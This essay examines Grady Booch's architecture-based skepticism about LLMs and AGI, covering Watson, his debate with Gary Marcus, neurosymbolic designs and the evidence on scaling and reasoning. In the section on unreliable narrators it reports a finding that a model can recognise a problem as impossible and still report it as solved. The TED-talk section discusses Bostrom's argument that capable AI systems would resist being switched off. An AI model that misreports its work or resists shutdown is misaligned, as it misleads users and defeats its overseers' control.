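# Grady Booch's software-engineering and systems-architecture case for AI skepticism

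## Who Grady Booch is and what he means by architecture

Grady Booch is an American software engineer best known as a co-author of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software. He thinks the mind is computable, so a machine could in principle have one. He also thinks building such a machine is a problem of architecture, and that making today's neural networks larger will not solve it.

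The networks he has in mind are mostly large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To make an LLM, developers run large amounts of text through the network and adjust the parameters until it is good at predicting what comes next. They then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data and parameters while keeping its basic design. Some leading figures in the industry expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI about as flexible and capable as a person across most tasks. In a December 2024 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, a software podcast and newsletter, Booch said that scaling would not produce AGI.

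### Fifty years of large systems

Booch's first job after the US Air Force Academy was at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in the late 1970s. He worked there on the Telemetry Integrated Processing System, a network of some 32 minicomputers, at a time when most software still ran on one machine. Every day, he recalls, a fresh printout of the data that all the programs shared hung on the side of each computer, because the shared data kept changing and everyone's code depended on it. (Stories like this one rest on Booch's memory. The 2024 interview survives in a machine-made transcript, Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, which garbles a good many names.)

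From 1979 to about 1981, Booch travelled the country helping defense contractors use Ada, the Pentagon's new programming language. Most programmers then divided a system by its algorithms, the procedures it had to carry out, an approach that worked badly once many machines shared data, ran in real time and failed at different moments. Booch's work with the contractors led to the Booch method, which divides a system into objects, each holding some data and the operations on it. He now thinks the method was right about objects but relied too heavily on inheritance, deriving one kind of object from another to reuse code.

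In the early 1980s Booch and two Academy classmates founded the company that became Rational Software. In the 1990s it brought together Booch, James Rumbaugh and Ivar Jacobson, who had competing methods, and the three merged their notations into UML. Booch wanted a language for thinking about a system, and he expected people to throw most of their diagrams away. He considered it a profound mistake to try to make later versions of UML generate programs. IBM bought Rational in February 2003, according to ACM SIGAda's short biography *Grady Booch*, and that year made him an IBM Fellow, a rank that works rather like academic tenure. In *Modeler Grady Booch in IBM-land*, Vaughan (2003) reported that Booch described his new job as being a "designated free radical".

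He also spent decades as an outside troubleshooter on systems ranging from pacemakers to subways. One client was the US Internal Revenue Service, which by his account has been trying to modernize its software since the 1960s. Some of that software, he says, is still assembly code (instructions one step above machine code) written for the IBM 360, a 1960s mainframe, and now runs on layers of emulators. Some of the tax rules exist only in that code, and the government makes new rules every year.

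### What counts as architecture

Booch writes in *Handbook of Software Architecture*, his reference website, that "all architecture is design, but not all design is architecture." He defines architecture as the significant design decisions that shape a system's form and function, and he measures a decision's significance by the cost of changing it.

In a program that manages a public library's loans, somebody has to decide how long a loan lasts and how to identify each book. If the library later extends loans from three weeks to four, a programmer edits one number. But suppose the program identifies books by title, and the catalogue, loan records, fines and reservations all come to rely on that choice. When the library buys a second copy of a popular novel, the program has no way to record which copy is overdue. Fixing this means rewriting all of those parts and converting years of stored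 records. The choice of how to identify books may have looked like the smaller one at the time, but although both choices were design, only that one was architecture.

The software writer Martin Fowler gives nearly the same definition in an article excerpted in *Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003). He says people call "architecture" whatever they wish they could get right early, because they expect it to be hard to change later. The same excerpt includes a more social definition from the computer scientist Ralph Johnson, who describes architecture as the understanding of a system that its expert developers share. Booch's definition is easier to apply to a particular decision. It also makes architecture depend on the tools available, since some decisions stop being architectural when a tool makes rewriting easy. Booch accepts this. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that cloud providers now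 sell ready-made answers to questions that once took up an architect's whole attention, such as how the parts of a system should pass messages to each other.

In *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast Oxide and Friends, Booch reduced his advice on making hard-to-change decisions well to crisp abstractions, attention to coupling and cohesion, and as much simplicity as the problem allows. An abstraction lets one part of a program use another without depending on how it works inside. If the library's programmers had written a single component to check whether a book was available, the other parts would never have depended on how it told books apart. Coupling is the degree to which parts depend on one another's details, and it made the mistake about titles so hard to fix. Cohesion is the degree to which the things inside one part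 belong together, as all the rules about fines would.

A system has conceptual integrity when the whole follows a consistent set of ideas, as if one mind had designed it. This is harder to check by looking at any one part. Booch's example is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, has overseen the kernel since the beginning, and Booch expects the design to drift when Torvalds retires.

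Drift is hard to undo because, as Booch puts it, "the code is the truth, but the code is not the whole truth". The code determines what the machine will do, but it does not record why the programmers chose one design, what they tried and rejected, or which odd-looking line is there because of a law that has since lapsed. The people who worked on the system knew those reasons, but with a system as old as the tax service's, some of them have died.

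Not every project needs this much care. Booch classifies software by how much formal accountability it requires, how much harm a failure would do, and how new and complex it is. A dating app built from familiar parts ranks low on all three, and he is content for people to build such things by prompting an AI. His example of work that still calls for architecture is a system that combines several LLMs with components that are not neural networks.

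### Taking the vocabulary to Watson

Booch brought these habits to AI through Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011. David Ferrucci, who led the project, asked him to give a lecture in his place. Booch agreed on condition that he could pick the topic, and he picked Watson's architecture. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) had already given an overview of the design, and Booch's slides reproduce the team's own diagrams, so his recollection that nobody had documented the architecture is too strong. He added an account of the system as built, which he worked out over several months from the source code and interviews with the developers.

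In *On Architecture*, Booch (2006) complained that software had no counterpart to the handbooks of older design disciplines. He had by then spent two years compiling one. His procedure, which he called an archeological dig, was to learn the domain, read the documents, interview the team, study the code, write down an interpretation, put that description to real use, and then repeat the process.

The system he found had about 130 components and more than a million lines of code. In *The Architecture of Watson*, the slides of a June 2011 talk, Booch (2011) classed it as a "pipe and filter" design, in which each stage processes its input and passes the result to the next. Watson first analyzed the clue, partly to determine which of some 2,500 types of thing the answer had to be. It then searched its stored sources, generated many candidate answers, scored them quickly, and gathered more evidence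 for the most promising ones. Separate components checked whether the dates and places fitted, whether a passage of text supported the answer, and whether the clue contained a pun. A last stage merged the scores, using weights learned from past questions, and ranked the answers by confidence.

Watson used machine learning, but it did not rely on a single network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, the design made no assumptions about what was inside a component, which could be hand-written, learned or probabilistic. The system learned how much to rely on each one. IBM Research (2010) had listed the reason among the project's key assumptions, which was that no single algorithm is perfect or complete. The components were written in different programming languages, and Schor (2011), in *Open architecture helps Watson understand natural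 language*, credited a shared framework called UIMA with making hundreds of them work together. An account of the team published by NASA (2013) describes an extensible architecture as a key to the team's progress, and reports that a few scientists who were used to searching alone for the one best formula could not adjust and left.

Watson understandably impressed Booch, since it was a famous success in AI that came from arranging many limited parts well. But it is now weak support for his wider thesis, because a single LLM can answer quiz questions of this kind without a hand-built pipeline of scorers. The task itself therefore did not require the architecture that Watson's builders needed in 2011.

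The slides also show how he talked about machine intelligence before LLMs. He called Watson "a reasoning system", and a few slides later he wrote that it does not understand, "nor does it think". He seems to have used "reasoning" to mean an explicit procedure of proposing answers, collecting evidence and weighing it. LLMs, which he calls "unreliable narrators", have no separate, identifiable stages like these. That may help explain why he later would not say that they reason.

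IBM's managers then asked him to lead a study of what the company should do with the technology. The study took about a year, and Booch says he told them plainly what Watson could not do and warned them against hyping it. By his account, a vice president talked over him while he was briefing the chief executive, he replied that the man was wrong, and nobody invited him to join the new Watson business. IEEE Computer Society's *IBM's Grady Booch Receives the 2016 IEEE-CS Computer Pioneer Award* (2016) confirms that he led IBM's strategic review of cognitive systems. It also reports that he was still working with the Watson Group's key architects in 2016, so he was less of an outcast than his story suggests. The only direct evidence for the warning is his own account, although the public slide about understanding and thinking shows that he held the view at the time.

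About a year before the 2024 interview, Booch had asked on Twitter for "sort of a UML for AI", a standard way to picture both the architecture and the activity of an LLM, and eventually of any artificial neural network. By the time of the interview he was advising on IBM's language models and had found that UML-like diagrams still worked, with boxes for whole subsystems and lines for the messages between them. He planned to try the approach on AlphaFold 3, a system for predicting the structure of proteins, whose code had just been released. Such diagrams suit the software around a network better than the network itself. A programmer can draw an LLM's layers on one page, but its behavior depends on parameters set by training rather than written by hand. Booch's maxim about code therefore applies more strongly here than at the tax service, where somebody once knew the reasons behind the code.

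### Three things called architecture

When Booch turns to AI, he uses "architecture" for three different things, often within a few sentences.

Sometimes he means model architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections inside one neural network. The standard example is the transformer, the design behind most LLMs. His definition fits this sense well, because changing the layers of a finished model generally means training it again at great expense, while changing the instructions a user types costs nothing. He uses this sense when he says that LLMs are unreliable by the nature of their architecture. Testing that claim requires either a mathematical argument about what such a network can compute or experiments on the model by itself. If larger models of the same design stop making a certain kind of error, the design did not cause it.

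At other times he means cognitive architecture, a design for how perception, memory, reasoning, goals and action fit together in a whole mind. One example is Self, a design for robots that he drew up around 2014, and he has since spent years with neuroscientists studying how the brain is organized. His definition of architecture fits less well here because nobody decided how the brain should be laid out, though he does allow that most architectures are emergent. Claims about cognitive architecture need evidence from neuroscience or, better, a working machine that does something other designs cannot. The brain's complicated layout does not show that every mind must have one.

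System architecture is the sense closest to his own trade. It covers the complete piece of software, including whatever surrounds a model, such as tools, memory and checkers. Watson is an example, and so is a chatbot that can search the web and run programs. Claims about this kind of architecture have to be tested on the whole system doing real work, and the results can change overnight even if the model stays the same. Suppose an LLM makes mistakes in long multiplication, and its developers connect it to a calculator. The product now multiplies correctly, though the model itself is no better at multiplication. An admirer of LLMs may take this as a refutation of Booch, while Booch may take it as proof that the model needed architecture around it all along.

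## Why he says a mind needs architecture and not just scale

Booch made his case most fully in early 2023, in an exchange that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in his newsletter. The two usually agree, and Marcus also doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI. But Marcus thought AGI would quite possibly arrive before the end of the century, while Booch thought it would take "a few generations".

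### The argument he put to Marcus

Booch's side of the exchange comes down to six claims:

1. The mind is computable.
2. A mind has many parts. Among them are reasoning, learning, memory, planning, goals, action selection (choosing what to do next), models of the world, of others and of oneself, and metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking.
3. Researchers are improving the parts, and the next decade will probably bring interesting progress on all of them.
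4. Nobody knows how to join the parts into a whole.
5. Larger models and better hardware will not supply the missing design.
6. Nothing in sight would squeeze the remaining work into a few decades, so AGI is generations away.

Booch points to the history of cognitive architectures to show that joining the components of a mind is the hard part. That history runs from the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, to designs such as Soar and ACT-R. He says the components kept improving but never came together as a whole mind. He quotes Newell, who said in 1990 that he came to worry about the architecture because explaining how a mind can exist in a physical universe meant knowing "how the gears clank".

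He also mentions a worm whose entire nervous system biologists have mapped, and jokes that no armies of armored artificial worms have followed. The example supports his point that knowing a system's parts and connections is not the same as understanding how they work together. It is weaker as an argument against LLMs, because their developers never set out to copy a nervous system.

His appeal to evolution is weaker. He says it took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to us, then later in the same exchange says it took several million. Neither figure is much use for estimating how long engineers would need, because evolution had no goal and could keep only changes that helped an animal at the time, whereas engineers can plan ahead and borrow from one another.

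Booch admits to "bias and hubris" here, since a systems architect who judges AI by its architecture will naturally find the architecture lacking. He had told Marcus that it is "never just a matter of software", citing self-driving cars, Air Force systems and the tax service. People who have spent decades on such projects have good reason to expect trouble in combining the parts. But they have mostly seen systems that programmers designed by hand, and a trained neural network is a different kind of system.

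### Marcus's reply

Marcus accepted most of this. He agreed that integration was a huge unsolved problem, and said that LLMs give an illusion of having solved it because they can talk about so much. He thought the field lacked ideas, as well as large databases of machine-interpretable knowledge. But he could not find a principled reason why the work should take more than 75 years.

Marcus's main example was genetics. For a long time people wrongly thought that genes were made of protein. Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure in 1953, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had a technique for copying it. Once the field had the right idea, it took less than 40 years to produce a powerful technology. Marcus thought AI could advance rapidly too, because programmers can test ideas quickly and a good one spreads within months. He thought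 that even if AGI needed a new kind of chip, that might take thirty years, not a hundred. If it needed seven more discoveries, at one a decade, that would take seventy years and he would still win.

His one large worry was that LLMs were absorbing money and talent that should go elsewhere. He guessed that within five years a substantial part of the field would look beyond them. His estimate for when AGI will arrive has not changed much since. The podcast Keen On America later reported that he expected it by 2100, but not in 2027 and perhaps not even by 2050.

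Booch and Marcus disagreed partly because they were predicting the arrival of different things. Booch's "synthetic mind" covers a spectrum from intelligence through consciousness to sentience and sapience. Marcus wanted only a machine as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person, and saw no need for it to be sentient. Booch replied that he avoids the term AGI, but he offered some tests. An AI should be able to apply skills it learned in video games to working a shipyard crane, finding its way along a New York street to shop, or cooking in a kitchen it has never seen. Marcus accepted these as the terms of a bet for a pizza.

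Booch's premises support the difficulty of the task much better than they support his timescale. His first five claims don't establish how fast the work will go. To conclude that it will take "generations", he would need to estimate how many ideas are missing and how often researchers find one. Marcus asked him for those estimates, and Booch called it the right question but gave no number. His timescale therefore rests on the sixth claim, which amounts to saying that in early 2023 he could see no shortcut. Marcus's own estimate is no firmer, because he made up the figure of seven discoveries and based the pace on a science that sped up, when a comparison with fusion power would have given a longer timescale.

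### The designs he favors

Booch has tried to do the joining himself in a design for robots called Self. He drew it up while working with NASA on problems raised by a crewed mission to Mars. In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a TED talk online by February 2017, he explained that a signal takes 13 minutes on average to get from Earth to Mars, which is too long for a crew in trouble, so the spacecraft would have to carry its own mission control. NASA was also considering humanoid robots that would build facilities on the surface before the astronauts arrived and then work alongside them. By his account in the Coconote transcript, Booch saw one afternoon how to design software for both the spacecraft and the robots.

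Self was a neurosymbolic system, meaning that it combined neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. It drew on three older ideas:

- **The society of mind**, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, holds that intelligence comes from many simple agents, none of which is intelligent alone.
- **The subsumption architecture**, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, stacks simple behaviors in layers that all run at once. A robot might have one layer that avoids obstacles and another that heads for the door, with the higher layer able to override the lower one. Neither needs a full map of the room.
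- **Strange loops**, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, are loops of self-reference, as when a system's picture of the world includes a picture of itself that then affects what it does.

Roughly, Minsky supplied the parts, Brooks a way for them to share control, and Hofstadter the model of self.

Booch's team experimented with Self on Robonaut 2, NASA's humanoid robot on the International Space Station. They wanted astronauts to be able to ask it questions, or tell it to carry out a scientific procedure or clean the filters. Woodside, an Australian oil and gas company, was interested in similar robots for its rigs. At its peak the project had 35 people across six IBM laboratories. Then IBM, which was losing money on Watson, dismissed everyone except Booch, who was hard to fire because he was a Fellow. He was still writing code for Self in 2024. His account includes no test results,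 so Self is good evidence of the kind of design he believes in, but not of whether it works.

Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) presented a more academic version of the idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. The eleven authors are listed in nearly alphabetical order, so Booch's share of the work can't be inferred from his place at the front. They started from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of human thought into "system 1", which is fast and intuitive, and "system 2", which is slow and deliberate. Machine learning loosely resembles the fast kind and symbolic logic the slow kind. They proposed combining many simple components, an approach that again followed Minsky and Brooks, under a "governance model" that decides which of them to trigger. This was a research agenda, not a finished design. Last, they asked other researchers which architectural choices would best support the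 vision, a problem that Booch later told Marcus nobody had solved.

Seven of Booch's co-authors then worked out a design without him. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". A fast solver always goes first and returns an answer with a confidence level. A metacognitive component then does a quick check and accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if there is no time for anything else. Otherwise it estimates how much better a slow solver would do, and starts one only if the expected improvement justifies the extra time and computing.

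Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, tested this on two kinds of puzzle. One was the classic puzzle of rearranging stacked blocks. In the other, the goal was usually for some agents to know which side of a coin in a locked box was up while others did not. Solvers had 60 seconds for each blocks problem and 90 for each coin problem. The slow solvers were established planning programs. The fast solvers either reused the plan from the most similar earlier problem or, for the blocks only, asked Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems. As a control, the researchers included a fast solver that picked an old plan at random.

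| Problems solved | Slow planner alone | With a random old plan | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (700 problems) | 586 | 587 | 671 |
| Coin in the box (240 problems) | 149 | 181 | 222 |

These gains are less impressive than they look because a plan counted as a solution if it met about half of the goals. This is why offering old plans at random could raise the coin score from 149 to 181. The best combination comfortably beat the random one and cut the average time on the coin problems from about 43 seconds to 14. On the blocks problems, it was slower than the planner alone, taking 18 seconds instead of 12.

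The blocks result also complicates Booch's argument. When the fast solver only reused similar old plans, the system solved 593 problems, barely more than the planner alone. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding Plansformer, a better-trained neural network whose plans the system used more than 600 times. The surrounding design helped by checking those plans.

A 2025 successor, *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, relied even more on neural networks. Khandelwal and colleagues used an ordinary LLM as the fast solver and a model trained for long step-by-step reasoning as the slow one. A metacognitive component gave the fast model feedback on its mistakes and let it try again. On graph coloring and code debugging, the fast model with this feedback often matched or beat the slow model in less time. The architecture around the models helped, but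 the designers no longer had to build the reasoning into it by hand.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that this pattern runs through the whole history of AI. He wrote that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while but then holds back progress, and eventually a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes their work. His examples include speech recognition, computer vision, and chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat programs full of human strategy. He wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop trying to write that complexity into programs and instead build methods that can discover it.

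Booch claims that scale will not join the parts of a mind into a whole. One objection is that training adjusts all of a network's parameters together to reduce a single measure of error, so it can produce whatever internal organization helps, including connections between abilities that no designer planned. If training can organize planning, memory and a model of other people in this way, nobody has to know how to architect them into a whole.

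Booch's answer is that LLMs are too simple for this. In the 2024 interview he called artificial neurons "an echo of a whisper" of real ones. He contrasted an LLM's plain stack of layers with the brain's cortical columns, its tangled loops through the thalamus, and the hormones that seem to carry messages of their own. He added that human intelligence grew in bodies that sense and act in the world, while an LLM gets mostly text and some images. All of this shows that LLMs differ greatly from brains. It does not show which of the differences matter, and Booch would need to name a task that the simpler design cannot do at any size. (His best candidate is forming new theories from data, a claim about LLMs' reasoning that needs its own test.)

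In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, however, Sutton argued that LLMs are the wrong foundation because they learn to imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Booch might well agree. But Sutton's remedy would be a more general learner, and a society of hand-designed parts is close to what he warns against in his essay.

### Whether scaling has run out

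In December 2024 Booch said that he and Marcus saw scale reaching diminishing returns. Researchers had known for years that this was true in one sense, because each further cut in a model's error takes a multiple of the computing power already used. People disagreed about whether the gains would become too small to be worth the money.

The next few months partly supported his view of the usual recipe of the time, which was to train a bigger network on more text. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then. By the company's figures, it scored 37 percent on a difficult high-school mathematics exam, up from 9 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. But a different kind of training helped far more than the added size did, since o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to work through problems at length, scored 87 percent.

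That supports Booch against anyone who thought size alone would be enough, but it does little to support his alternative, because the new training left the basic network design in place. The extra computing power went to practice on problems and to longer working before each answer. Nobody had to add a separate module for goals or a model of self.

Later evidence is less favorable to Booch. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it reported using about ten times as much computing power for this kind of training as before and still seeing clear gains. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and one more tenfold increase does not show how long the gains will last. Still, the result suggests that there was room left to scale a few months after his remark, at least with the newer training.

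Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a further architecture remains to be found. Whether this concedes Booch's point depends on which kind of architecture Altman means. Booch is asking for a design of a whole mind, whereas a successor to the transformer would be a new model architecture, which companies would presumably then scale up.

He also said in the 2024 interview that if he needed a nuclear power plant to build his systems, he was "probably doing the wrong architecture". The remark was topical because Microsoft had agreed that September to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island once its owner reopened it. It has some force, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But a data center may need a power station because its models are wasteful or because hundreds of millions of people use them, and the cause can't be determined from total power demand alone. Booch's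 remark is a reason to look for a design that uses less energy, but it is weak evidence of whether the current approach will reach its goal, since even a wasteful design can work.

### What he fears and what he does not

In the TED talk, Booch called the fear of an unfeeling superintelligence unfounded. He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that such a machine could threaten humanity. Booch's first reason was that people teach these systems instead of programming them, and pass on their values in doing so. An AI legal assistant that learns from a body of law, for example, would also pick up its sense of mercy and justice. He thought a lone criminal would lack the resources for the training that a dangerous system would need. He also argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He said the computer HAL in the film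 *2001* could kill its crew only because it controlled the whole ship, and that no AI will control the whole world. He added that if all else fails, "we can always unplug them".

Booch's distinction between knowing and doing is sound engineering, but its importance depends on the system's architecture, specifically on what people connect an AI to, and that has changed since his talk. Companies now routinely let LLMs run programs, send messages and operate other software. Anyone can also download a capable model that someone else paid to train, which weakens his point about lone criminals. Booch's line about unplugging doesn't address Bostrom's main argument, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Booch described Bostrom's concern as a worry about machines with an insatiable thirst for information.

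By February 2026 Booch had not changed his mind about superintelligence. He told Oxide and Friends that he worried instead about billionaires who want to use AI to increase their power. He said software mainly changes the balance of power, and he compared it to nuclear weapons in that respect.

Yet he had told Marcus that he would be frightened if a synthetic intelligence suddenly appeared within a single generation. He thought humanity was not ready for one and no government had the wisdom to deal with it. He said a giant corporation would undoubtedly own such a mind, and he asked what rights individuals would then have, whether people would treat the new minds as slaves, and how far the minds would widen the gap between rich and poor.

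The two positions are compatible because in both, Booch worries about what people and companies would do, but only if a synthetic mind is a long way off. He can be calm about superintelligence because he thinks society has generations to prepare, and that timescale is the least supported part of his argument.

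## Why he says language models cannot reason reliably

Booch makes four separate claims about the reasoning of LLMs, though he tends to make them in one breath:

1. LLMs are "unreliable narrators" by the nature of their architecture.
2. Their simple layering leaves out most of the brain's structure.
3. They have no bodies, and human intelligence grew in bodies.
4. They cannot produce new theories from data.

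The fourth claim used to be broader. In the 2024 interview, according to Coconote's transcript, Booch said of LLMs that "they do not reason". In February 2026 he said on Oxide and Friends that LLMs can do induction and deduction, which are both kinds of reasoning, but are "architecturally incapable" of a third kind, abduction. He did not explain the change. The newer claim is more useful because it identifies something an LLM should fail to do. It applies only to LLMs, since he told Marcus in 2023 that he expected astonishing progress on machine abduction within a few decades.

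### The quarrel over Galactica

Booch was already arguing about this in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Meta had just released an online demo of Galactica, an LLM whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* quotes the company's description of a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it would turn a typed prompt into a paper with references and formulas. Galactica also produced plausible falsehoods, and after an outcry Meta took the demo down within three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) reproduces a tweet in which LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by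 casually misusing it".

Booch says he told LeCun on Twitter that Galactica was great work but asked whether he realized the implications. According to Booch, the only source for this part of the story, LeCun dismissed the question and eventually blocked him after he kept asking it. The two may have disagreed less about LLMs than the quarrel suggests, because a few months later Marcus counted LeCun among the researchers who thought current systems were not enough.

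### Whether the architecture is to blame

An unreliable narrator in fiction is one whose account the reader can't take on trust. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, explain why the label might suit an LLM. When a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the model calculates which words are likely to come next rather than consulting a record of the Moon landing. "Neil Armstrong" is likely because the name often follows such words in the training text. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers by the same process.

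The astrology example poses a problem for Booch, though, because a model trained on astronomy could have the same layers and differ only in its training. Developers now also reward models for correct answers after the first round of training, so a likely answer is no longer just one that resembles what people have written.

Reliability can vary widely within one family of models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in a set of solvable ones in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs, although the two models' first-run scores were too close to show which was better. If OpenAI built both on broadly the same design, that design can't be what made Sol inconsistent.

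But the paper's main finding closely fits Booch's phrase. A model can correctly identify a problem as impossible in its working and still report it as solved, which makes the report unreliable.

### Layers and bodies

Because of its simple layering, a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each piece of text it produces, so a single pass can't handle some problems that need a long chain of dependent steps. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limit largely disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps and read them back. Given enough steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer could finish in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

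The cognitive scientist Ron Sun makes a psychological version of Booch's complaint in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024). He compares LLMs to human intuition, which also comes from a lot of repeated experience and which people often put into words without planning the sentence. He argues that explicit reasoning by rules needs a separate symbolic component. Companies have since released models trained to work through problems at length, and these do much of their explicit reasoning in text, without such a component.

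Booch conceded in 2024 that many kinds of intelligence probably exist besides the human kind. This weakens the argument from embodiment, because people's way of acquiring intelligence need not be the only one. Sun agrees with Booch about cognitive architecture but does not think language is cut off from the real world. He thinks an enormous body of text contains a good deal of common sense about how objects and people behave.

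Spatial judgment ought to be a weak point for a system without a body. *FlowBench* (2026) tests it with questions about how objects are arranged in a scene and how a movement changes the arrangement:

| Correct answers | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 (low effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Thresholds, such as how many objects are near | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

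People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. People did worst when the movement changed which object was in front. They got 54 percent of those questions right, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement. The models had no special geometric component, and the researchers could not tell whether scale, data or something else explained their scores. So a system can learn to judge space well without a body, although physical tasks such as cooking are much harder than judging pictures.

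### Three ways to reason about a wet lawn

Floridi and colleagues use a wet lawn to explain abduction, and the same lawn will do for the other two kinds of reasoning:

- **Deduction** applies a rule. Rain always wets the lawn, and it rained last night, so the lawn is wet.
- **Induction** finds a rule. The lawn was wet after each of the last fifty rainy nights, so rain wets the lawn.
- **Abduction** looks for an explanation. The lawn is wet this morning, and rain would explain that, so it probably rained.

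Unlike deduction, abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Wet grass suggests rain, for example, but somebody may have left a sprinkler on. Abduction is still the natural way to decide what to check next.

Some philosophers separate weak abduction, which only proposes an explanation, from strong abduction, which picks the best of several. Probability theory offers one way to pick. The probability of a hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e* is proportional to how well *h* predicts *e*, multiplied by how probable *h* was beforehand:

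P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

Suppose it rains on three nights in ten, the sprinkler runs on one night in ten, and either is certain to wet the lawn. If the lawn is wet, rain is three times as probable as the sprinkler. But if the street is dry, the sprinkler becomes the better explanation, because rain would very probably have wet the street too.

Booch defines abduction as "the production of theories from data". This is more demanding than reasoning about familiar things like rain and sprinklers, because a new theory may need something that nobody has thought of. For example, he says an LLM trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never have discovered cells and viruses, because they lay outside its training data.

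The example doesn't work for cells, because the LLM's training text would already have described them. Robert Hooke wrote about cells in 1665, and by 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann had argued that plants and animals are made of them. Viruses are a better choice, but a brilliant biologist locked in a library in 1850 would not have discovered them either, because nobody had done the experiment. In the 1890s researchers found that sap from diseased tobacco plants stayed infectious after passing through a filter fine enough to stop bacteria. A fair test would give that result to an LLM trained on no later biology and see whether it proposed an infectious agent unlike any known bacterium.

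### What a model does and how it does it

Floridi and colleagues argue that LLMs only appear to abduce. They accept that LLMs often produce plausible explanations and come close to human scores on tests of choosing the best explanation for a story. They attribute this to training on text in which people explain things. They say an LLM by itself generates hypotheses but does not check them against reality.

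This is nearly the reverse of Booch's claim that LLMs cannot come up with theories. Floridi and colleagues say LLMs can come up with candidate theories but cannot test them. If they are right, connecting the model to something that tests its candidates would supply much of what is missing.

Their argument also concerns the process inside the model, so no output could refute it, however good. Booch makes the same kind of claim when he says that LLMs have "no theory from which they can build". But his claim that an LLM would never have discovered viruses is a prediction about behavior, and a comparable discovery by an LLM would count against it. An engineer deciding what to use a system for mostly needs to know how it behaves.

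Researchers have looked for theories inside networks, with mixed results. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. So learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of what generates it. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the orbits well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. That network had learned the pattern without the theory, which is what Booch says LLMs do. Both networks were small and specialized, so neither result settles what happens inside a leading LLM.

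### Explaining the unexplained

In October 2026 an LLM solved a puzzle that resembles the wet lawn. ECDSA, a widely used digital signature standard, depends on mathematical curves, and each curve in question came from an arbitrary starting number, or seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, which led some people to suspect a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best account was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

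Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reported that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA's programmer had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the answer. The match is almost certainly not luck, because two years contain about 63 million seconds and a 20-byte seed has more than 10<sup>48</sup> possible values.

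This is abduction by the ordinary definition, at least as behavior, because Claude went from puzzling data to the cause that explained it. It does not meet Booch's stricter definition, since programmers have known about clocks and random number generators for decades. The explanation is also incomplete, because the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the government published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the missing ones.

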